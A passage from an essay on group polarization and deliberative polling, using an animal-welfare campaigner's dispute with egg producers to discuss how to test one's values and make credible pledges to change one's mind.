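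One explanation is that like-minded people supply one another with arguments for one side. Suppose a question has ten good arguments on each side, and each Boulder resident knows three random liberal arguments and one random conservative one. If six residents pool their arguments, they will have on average 8.8 liberal arguments and 4.7 conservative ones. The liberal lead has doubled from two arguments to about four, although nobody has said anything false or unreasonable. If three of the residents are replaced by people from Colorado Springs who each know three conservative arguments and one liberal one, the group will have on average about 7.5 arguments for each side.

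This can't be the whole explanation. Someone who judged by the proportion of arguments on each side would become more moderate in the first group, since the liberal share of the arguments she knows would fall from 75 to 65 per cent. Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers, also thinks people compare themselves with those around them and shift their views to keep up with them.

Fishkin and colleagues designed their poll to weaken both effects. They assigned people at random to groups of about 13, so most groups included members of both parties. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing material, which gave the best case for and against each proposal. Moderators hid their own opinions and tried to make sure the group considered every argument in the briefing. Participants could question panels of experts who disagreed with each other and send queries to neutral fact-checkers. To reduce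 the pressure to conform, the researchers held no votes, asked for no joint verdict and collected people's final opinions confidentially.

No single experiment has removed these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The difference in who was in the room probably matters, because it affects both the arguments people hear and the opinions they compare themselves with. Discussion itself also seems to matter. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports an experiment inside a deliberative poll about an airport and tax revenue sharing around New Haven, Connecticut. Fishkin and colleagues cite it among the evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all.

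A weekend retreat with other animal campaigners would therefore be a poor test of the campaigner's values, even if they argued fiercely. A random sample of Americans might not be much better. It would include people from both political parties, but nearly all of them would eat eggs, so on this question they might be as like-minded as the groups in Boulder. She needs people who disagree about hens in particular, such as farmers, vets, people who think animals don't count, and people who think she is far too timid.

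In a later round of America in One Room, on democratic reform, Republicans and Democrats also moved closer on voting rights and access to the ballot, according to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*. The share of participants who were dissatisfied fell by 18 points to 54 per cent, dropping 31 points among Republicans and 11 among Democrats.

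But people who change their views over a weekend may change them back. PolicyEd says that participants in America in One Room eventually returned to their old opinions, although they remained more likely to engage in civil society. Perhaps they forgot the arguments once they were home among their usual friends and news sources, or perhaps they had only been going along with the group while they were there. If the campaigner changes her mind, she should write down her reasons on Sunday evening and reread them in six months. If they still seem good but she has gone back to her old view, her surroundings probably had more to do with it than her judgement.

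### Making the commitment believable

The egg producers can't see whether the campaigner is open to changing her mind, so she needs to show them. One way to do this is to say in advance what would change it. Cognitive therapists do something like this with patients who are convinced that everyone hates them. A patient might agree to ask her boyfriend whether he hates her, after predicting what he will say. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander admits that very occasionally he discovers everyone really does hate the patient. He then switches to helping her with social skills or finding better friends.

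General promises are easy to break. In March 2011 Anthony Watts, an American blogger who thought that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated global warming, wrote that he would accept whatever a new study led by the physicist Richard Muller found, even if it proved him wrong. That October, Muller's team reported that the warming was real and that badly placed stations had not distorted the record. Muller, who had also been a sceptic, publicly changed his mind. Watts rejected the result, objecting among other things that the study covered the wrong period. He would have found it harder to back out if he had named the period beforehand.

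The campaigner could promise to stop demanding outdoor systems if, over the next year, hens on ten named farms break more bones outdoors than in the new barns. A promise like this is harder to write about a value judgement, such as how much a hen's pain counts, but she could say what kind of argument would move her. For example, she might give up her principle if someone showed that it required her to let a child die to spare a thousand hens a broken leg. She could also list the influences that shouldn't move her, such as exhaustion or a wish to be liked, and ask a friend to hold her to the list. This would give her some protection against a series of small changes in her values that she might regret, like the pills in the Gandhi example.

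A joint investigation gives the two sides less room to make excuses, because they approve the method before either knows the result. Alexander points out that they needn't respect each other. The project would still work if one team were complete fools and the other were secretly laughing at them, as long as both acted in good faith. But the investigation commits them only to a finding. The campaigner could sign a report that favours barns and keep demanding outdoor systems, though everyone would then know that her promise to listen had meant little.

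The two sides can commit themselves to action with pledges that take effect only if both sign. The producers might promise to convert half their barns if the outdoor system does better, and the campaigner might promise to leave barns alone for five years if it doesn't. If each side values winning at 10 and losing at −10, and is 70 per cent sure of winning, each expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 by signing. If only the campaigner were bound, the producers could benefit from a result in their favour and ignore one against them.

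A pledge can also require less than complete obedience to the group. In 2004 the government of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens, most of them chosen by lot, to recommend a voting system, and promised beforehand to hold a referendum on any change they proposed. The next year 58 per cent of voters supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60 per cent the government had required. The government had kept its promise without having to adopt a system it might have thought was a mistake.

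The campaigner should be more cautious than a government choosing a voting system, because the hens will suffer much of the harm if she binds herself to a bad result. She should accept a binding verdict only for a limited time, and only from a group she has good reason to think is more reliable than she is. She can't promise to believe the verdict, but she can keep her word by leaving the barns alone for five years. The pledge should allow her to tell anyone who asks that she still thinks the group was wrong, because somebody has to be able to point out a mistake if the group made one.
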